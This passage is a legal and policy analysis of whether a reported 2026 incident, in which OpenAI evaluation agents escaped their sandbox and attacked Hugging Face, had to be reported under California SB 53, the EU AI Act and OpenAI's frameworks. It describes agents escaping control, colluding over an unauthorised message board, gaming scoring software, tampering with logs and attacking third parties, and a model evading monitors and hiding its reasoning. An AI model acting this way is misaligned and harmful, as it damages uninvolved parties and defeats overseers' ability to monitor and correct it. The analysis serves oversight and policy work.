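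The last item in SB 1047's list, other grave harms of comparable severity, added a standard to a set of fairly specific rules. It could have covered a model that disabled a state's emergency telephone lines for a week, even if nobody could count the resulting deaths or put a price on the damage. SB 53 has no such clause, which makes it more predictable for developers but means it cannot cover kinds of disaster that legislators failed to list. The EU's definition is broader than both. It can include damage to fundamental rights, such as discrimination on a very large scale, even if nobody dies and no property is destroyed.

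### SB 53's listed causes and exclusions

A risk of 51 deaths is not enough to make a risk catastrophic under SB 53. The deaths must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following, as set out in the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
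- acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words about human oversight exclude many cases. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the model is closely supervised, so the attack may not fit any item on the list. The bill as it stood in July 2025 would have covered it. Under that draft, a model had a "dangerous capability" if it could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

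The draft also counted harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final law counts only harm from a single incident. If a model attacked 100 hospitals over several months and did $20 million of damage at each, the total would be $2 billion. The draft's wording could have allowed the damage from all the attacks to be added together, but the final law allows this only if the attacks count as one incident.

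Under SB 53, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares also does not count as property damage, so if a cyberattack costs $300 million to repair and reduces the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts.

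LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition relatively broad because a danger can qualify without a clear violation of the law, but notes that the definition covers only specific types of risk above a high threshold.

### The facts of the breach

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could hack. The agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because they would have distorted the results. It had also confined the agents to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

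The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that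 its own agents had carried it out, and announced this the next day. Axios also reports that the agents got into an account at another, unnamed service and the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

Nobody was injured, and the known financial loss was small compared with $1 billion.

### Four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois define the term identically. Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with each kind.

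| What happened | What else the definition requires | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accessed, changed or stole a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialised | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No |
| The developer lost control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
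| A model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The argument is therefore about whether the breach is reportable as deception, whose definition joins several conditions with "and".

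Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might also have simply used every available means to solve the task. Public reports in July did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Commentators disagree about which evaluations the law excludes. KQED reported that it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. An experiment designed to get a model to lie to its supervisors would be excluded. OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking and was not designed to test whether the agents would deceive OpenAI or attack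 a real company.

Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models. A breach with limited losses and no injuries also seemed far from mass death or a billion dollars of damage. They concluded that it was unclear whether the law required a report.

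### What the August investigation adds

OpenAI later allowed outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days working at OpenAI's premises. The report on their work, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August.

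According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours, agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

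These findings make the case for deception much stronger. Developers use logs to monitor their models, so an agent that falsifies them is deceiving the developer to subvert monitoring. It is no longer plausible that the agents used every available means but hid nothing. The findings do not affect the condition on evaluations, unless OpenAI designed the test to see whether agents would tamper with records.

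Whether the breach met the condition on catastrophic risk remains open to argument. In favour of reporting, the definition requires only evidence of greater risk, not actual harm. The breach involved two of SB 53's listed causes, an autonomous cyberattack and the evasion of a developer's control, though on a small scale. An attack coordinated by hundreds of agents is better evidence of danger than a high score on a hacking test. SB 53 must also be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", one of which is to alert the public to serious risks. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the episode "a major warning shot".

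One argument against reporting is that the statute gives no baseline for measuring an increase and does not define how large an increase must be to count as "material". Another is that a warning about AI in general is not the same as evidence about one model's chance of causing a billion dollars of damage. The investigation makes it reasonable to conclude that the breach was reportable, but OpenAI could still argue in good faith that it was not.

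If the 15 days began on 20 July, they ended on 4 August, three weeks before the investigators published their findings. OpenAI may have known about the tampering sooner, since it held the records. But a duty that starts when a developer discovers deception gives developers little reason to look for it quickly.

### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The outside investigation had not yet been published. In September the office still defended a narrow reporting duty, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company.

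That is a fair description of the law, and there are good reasons to limit what must be reported. Earlier in 2026, METR had reported that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. If companies had to report every attempt, officials would receive many trivial reports, and companies that test their models thoroughly would look worse than those that don't.

But these reasons do not justify a threshold as high as the current one. A report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. California later alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A state office could handle even 80 such reports.

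Arnold and Llerena's more basic objection is that it often takes an investigation to establish whether an incident involved deception or showed increased risk. Yet the law requires a report only if the incident meets those conditions, so officials may never receive the information they need to judge whether it did. They propose that deception or loss of control should each be enough to require a report, and that unexpected events and security failures should count too. Because the reports are short, a broad definition would add little work for companies. Lawmakers could keep narrower definitions for more demanding disclosures, and let companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent incidents.

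The objection has particular weight because the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A reporting duty that mostly begins after deaths or injuries produces little evidence that the public would not have anyway.

Reporting the breach might not have told the public much either. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about them each year. OpenAI's voluntary account gave more detail than the law requires in a report.

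Officials might also have learned of the breach through other channels in SB 53. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* also invites members of the public to report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have used the same portal. But a victim seldom knows whether an attacking model deceived its developer, and Hugging Face did not know at first whose model it was.

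### Earlier wording that fitted better

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have required a report. Legislators then changed each of the relevant definitions.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Final law | Effect on the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | No harm required | Death or bodily injury | None, unless someone accessed OpenAI's weights |
| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death or bodily injury | Probably reportable only under the draft |
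| Deception of the developer | No condition on catastrophic risk | Must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably reportable under the draft, disputed under the law |

Hugging Face presumably spent money responding to the breach, although a lawyer could dispute whether that counts as damage to its rights in money or property. After the August findings, the deception clause is the clearer basis for covering the breach.

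The change was one of several amendments made to meet opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which says that some kinds of incident now had to "actually result in harm". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Yet a press release from the office of the bill's author, California State Senator Scott Wiener, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. It omitted the conditions about harm, so a reader would have expected the law to cover what happened in July.

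Wiener now believes that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the breach because an incident could qualify in several ways. The bill would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. These included a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The breach seems to fit both, and neither required an injury or deception.

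His claim is plausible but not certain. A developer could still have argued that the breach did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and could make much the same argument under SB 53. The original RAISE Act similarly listed several kinds of incident, joined by "or", and required increased risk for all of them. New York replaced that definition with California's in March 2026, less than four months before the attack.

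### Whether it was a "serious incident" in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to any one of these:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
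- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is much lower than California's, because the harm can affect a single person. The breach killed nobody and disrupted no power grid, but it might qualify if the agents took Europeans' personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. In late July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data.

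The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. It gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company's internal systems would be hard to describe as anything other than such a breach, so the case for a duty to report is clearest under the Code.

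Applying the Act to the breach is complicated because its duties mainly concern models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. Hugging Face is also an American company, although it has a large European presence. Location would matter less in another case mentioned by Mission Local, which cites Reuters as saying that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. The reporting duty already applied by then, but the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. Reports to the AI Office are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

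### Proposals to amend SB 53

When Mission Local asked the governor's office about criticism of SB 53, a spokesperson said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". At the signing, the Governor of California (2025) announced yearly recommendations for "appropriate updates to the law". But the Department of Technology's annual review is only required to consider which models and developers the law covers. It does not have to revisit the definitions that mattered in July, those of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk".

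OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It proposed defining a potential serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

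This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" means that nobody would have to wait for the harm. Its other elements are narrower than they look:

| Incident | Third party's security bypassed? | Confidential information at risk? | Covered by OpenAI's wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents hijack a public website but could not reach any private data | Yes | No | No |
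| Agents take over OpenAI's own servers | No | Possibly | No |
| A model escapes its test environment and posts on a public website | No | No | No |

The last two examples match claims about real events. OpenAI disclosed in July that a different unreleased model had escaped and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and California's lawsuit alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Both would be losses of control, arguably the main concern of such a law. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security, but a duty to have such protections doesn't by itself require developers to report when the protections fail.

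The legislature did not change the definition in 2026. In September the governor signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would directly amend the definition of a critical safety incident. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would extend the definition to include the past summer's losses of control. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess catastrophic risks before using a new model internally, and the state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers. The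 state could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one, which would help when the initial report is too short.

White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* lists AB 1 among several AI safety bills for the session that begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. If AB 1 passes, its final definition may be narrower, as happened with SB 53.

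### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The state did not need a new definition to sue. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

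The unfair competition law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A public nuisance is, roughly, something harmful that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and the state can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to remove it. Both laws set standards rather than bright-line rules, and neither mentions AI, training compute or a minimum number of deaths. California courts have applied public nuisance law to products before. In 2017, an appeals court upheld an order that made former lead-paint manufacturers pay to remove hazards from older homes.

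The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that the company misled the public by saying it tested its models securely and monitored them closely. These claims do not depend on whether an agent deceived OpenAI or whether the incident was part of an evaluation. The state relies on OpenAI's conduct over a long period, including similar attacks on other organisations.

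Much will depend on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", and the alert of 27 June supports that view. But Arnold and Llerena, writing in July before the alert was public, found it hard to imagine that OpenAI had expected its agents to escape. For its nuisance claim, the state must also connect a breach of one company's systems with harm to the wider public. It argues that future escapes could endanger anyone who relies on a connected computer.

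OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. In its first public account, the company acknowledged that it needed stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests. By late August, it said it was monitoring its agents' tool use and actions more closely. The state's claims remain untested, and many concern internal decisions that OpenAI has not fully disclosed. In its complaint, the state accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

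The lawsuit shows how general law can apply to conduct outside a specialised definition, but it is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. California sued four months after the attack, which it knew about only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed it. Other developers cannot tell from the words "unfair" or "nuisance" how secure a test environment has to be, and they may have to wait years for a court to explain.

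## Long-range autonomy and the Critical level in OpenAI's frameworks

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company can break the law by breaking a commitment it wrote itself. In 2026, OpenAI faced two public disputes over the wording of its commitments. In February, critics accused it of skipping safeguards that it considered necessary only for a model with "long-range autonomy". In July, critics argued that the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to stop development.

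### The High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, each with a High and a Critical threshold.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the making of a threat without human intervention |
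| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Builds exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack by itself |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

In general, a High capability significantly increases a danger that already exists, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

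OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to causing harm. The harm must be severe, must not have been possible without advanced AI, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying it did not meet the criteria.

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must secure it during development and "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before releasing it. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. For all three categories, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

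An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test scores and makes a "holistic judgment", based on all the evidence, about whether the model has reached a threshold. It sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a deputy, who decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Because test scores alone do not determine the outcome, these thresholds are standards more than bright-line rules.

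The framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

### From "model autonomy" to long-range autonomy

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked "model autonomy" as a separate category with four levels, from Low to Critical. A model was Critical if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, escape OpenAI's security, or conduct AI research entirely by itself.

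Version 2 divided this category into three. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" and "long-range autonomy" to a list of research categories, because it considered their threat models too immature for the same scrutiny.

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. The definition includes deceiving people where the attack requires it. Long-range autonomy is a research category, so it has no High or Critical level, and the framework contains no test or score for judging whether a model has the ability. This mattered mainly because OpenAI also used the term in the entry on cybersecurity, where it became the subject of the February dispute.

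### The clause on misalignment

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the company's cut-offs on all three of its hacking benchmarks. In one of them, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks.

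The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that a High rating in cybersecurity, unlike in the other categories, triggers safeguards against the model's own misalignment as well as against misuse by customers. Misalignment here means behaviour that the model's developers did not intend. The clause calls for safeguards of a High standard "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment".

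The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read this literally. It said OpenAI needed the safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only when a model's High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked.

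| A model that is High in cybersecurity and... | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| lacks long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Not required |
| may or may not have it | Safeguards required | Depends on how OpenAI resolves the doubt |

The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework, but in a neighbouring column that describes the risk. OpenAI wrote there that a model that had long-range autonomy and could get around its monitoring and sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) might undermine the company's control over every other risk. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since safeguards are normally designed to address a risk, and this risk depends on autonomy.

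The rest of the document supports the Midas Project's reading. The clause includes the qualifiers "large-scale" and "internal" but not autonomy. The list of research categories separately suggests a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any tracked category. The cybersecurity clause would add very little if it had the same condition.

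Appendix C.2, which the clause cites, is the strongest evidence. It lists several ways for OpenAI to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, including evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Listing this option only makes sense if the duty exists before anyone has settled whether the model has that ability. On this reading, OpenAI could still have relied on the model's inability to act autonomously, but it would have had to demonstrate it.

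### Judging autonomy without a test

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in the proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

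The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on hard problems after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the realistic, multi-stage attack scenarios that the security laboratory Irregular gave it.

OpenAI rated the model High because it could not rule that level out, but it considered the model to lack long-range autonomy because it had no evidence to the contrary. The two questions overlap, since one ability OpenAI could not rule out, automating complete cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, is close to its own definition of long-range autonomy. It is hard to see how proxy tests could rule out long-range autonomy but not this ability, except perhaps on the point about deceiving people, which the network simulations did not obviously measure.

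OpenAI was already monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

In the same document, OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it would make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, which is a fair criticism even if one accepts OpenAI's account of what it meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 does not expressly extend that approach to safety frameworks.

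OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### Whether the Hugging Face models were Critical

The second dispute began when OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it passes either of two tests:

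- **The exploit test.** With suitable tools, the model can find and exploit zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's makers. It must be able to do this for flaws "of all severity levels", in many hardened, critical systems in the real world, without human intervention.
- **The strategy test.** The model can devise a novel attack strategy against hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

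Several experts thought the models involved met this definition, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). The agents had used a zero-day flaw to escape from their test environment. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, noted that the agents had worked independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and chained several zero-days together. Calvin also thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

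Johnston also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The exploit test requires flaws of "all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the agents had found the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The test also requires exploits in "many" systems, and one series of break-ins does not show what a model can do to a wide range of them.

OpenAI had already made this test easier to meet. The 2023 version required exploits "across all software projects", which hardly any model could have achieved, while version 2 requires them only in many hardened systems. But version 2 kept the phrase about severity, which, read literally, could exempt a model that finds only the most dangerous flaws and overlooks trivial ones. OpenAI almost certainly didn't intend that, and a more sensible reading is that the model's range must extend to the most severe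 flaws.

The strategy test fits the breach better because it mentions neither severity nor the number of systems. The agents chose their own target and completed the attack. It remains unclear whether their strategy was "novel" and whether Hugging Face's systems were "hardened", and the framework defines neither term.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating. In August, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. OpenAI has since deactivated the other model, which was unreleased, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI therefore no longer needs to decide whether that model's development can continue, but it remains unclear whether it should have halted development earlier.

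The breach also revived the February argument. OpenAI had accepted that a model needed misalignment safeguards if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. GPT-5.6 Sol had High cyber capability, and the agents had reportedly operated on their own for days. Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could reply that an evaluation is not a "large-scale internal deployment", another term the framework leaves undefined. But hundreds of agents took part, and it would be strange to call an activity that included an attack on a company too small to need the safeguards.

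### Astra's path to release

OpenAI soon had to apply the Critical level to another model, Astra, which it said had played no part in the breach. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment of Astra | Training and release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security requirements |
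| 18 August | May be Critical | Largest planned training run on hold, smaller runs continue |
| 28 August | No new announcement | Restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Critical | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained the final rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working on them, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it also took over a computer through a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

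These results bear directly on Johnston's doubt about severity, because a flaw that gives an attacker control of an operating system is the kind he had in mind. They mostly support the exploit test, although OpenAI did not specify which of the two tests Astra had passed. Its plain-language summary of the threshold also omitted the phrase "all severity levels". If a few demonstrations on a browser and an operating system are enough to establish an ability across "many" systems, OpenAI now reads the threshold fairly broadly. This reading is cautious, but it makes the company's silence about the Hugging Face models harder to understand.

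### "Halt" and pause

OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level, but it paused only some of its work. After the breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. A significant number of Astra workloads also stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place.

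Whether this kept the promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 1 September, when OpenAI first rated Astra Critical, the company already believed its safeguards were adequate, so it had no reason to halt. If it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the level out, the smaller training runs are hard to reconcile with the word "halt".

Version 2 requires a halt only once a model reaches the Critical threshold. If OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework requires extra safeguards during development but no halt. This favours the later date for the start of the halt. But in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same caution to Astra, the halt would have started on 7 August.

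The wording on when a halt ends is also loose. Development may resume once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so on a literal reading the company could end the halt by writing a document. Other parts of the framework prevent this by requiring safeguards that actually minimise the risk during development, but the appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. In its September announcement, OpenAI said that Critical safeguards had to stop criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

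The 2023 framework restricted further development of Critical models but expressly allowed work that made them safer, while Version 2 has no such exception. An exception would be sensible, because developers may need to train a dangerous model further to make it refuse harmful requests. Some of the training that continued in August may have served that purpose, and OpenAI said it was moving safety work to the new secure environments first.

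OpenAI reported that the pauses caused considerable costs and delays, and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. But training continued on a smaller scale, which an outsider who had read "halt further development" would probably not have expected.

### Why OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient

OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2. The standard still has no fixed number, and OpenAI used several kinds of evidence to decide that Astra met it.

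OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account checks back up the model's refusals. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

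To test for misalignment, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

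The test addresses the right danger, but a model that behaves well in one simulated environment may not in another. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release. The overview disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests that instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. OpenAI's case therefore depends more on Astra behaving well than on the company's ability to catch misbehaviour.

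OpenAI added that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models but less so about testing, because OpenAI had switched off its filters for that evaluation.

### The framework that OpenAI wrote for the law

OpenAI now names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. This document is separate from the Preparedness Framework, and it also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice.

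| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from one incident |
| Models covered | Models that could plausibly reach a new threshold, including some that OpenAI uses only internally | Models above the legal compute thresholds, mainly once OpenAI has released them |
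| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, with an almost identical test |
| Result of reaching it | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The Frontier Governance Framework looks stricter because its scale of harm is lower. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework when it stopped tracking persuasion. The Frontier Governance Framework's figure of 50 includes only deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. This should make little difference, since the figure is an example and the document elsewhere adopts the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

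Its other terms are weaker. It applies to models used only inside the company "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. An unreleased model that attacks another company during a test might fit that description, but its coverage is much less certain than that of a public product. The document also has no equivalent of the clause on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Autonomy appears in its tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory.

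It also does not repeat the promise to halt development. It says that a model with acceptable remaining risk "may be approved for continued development", which implies that OpenAI could withhold approval, but it does not require a pause at Tier 3. If this is the only document that SB 53 makes enforceable, California could not enforce the word "halt" against OpenAI, however one interprets the events of August.

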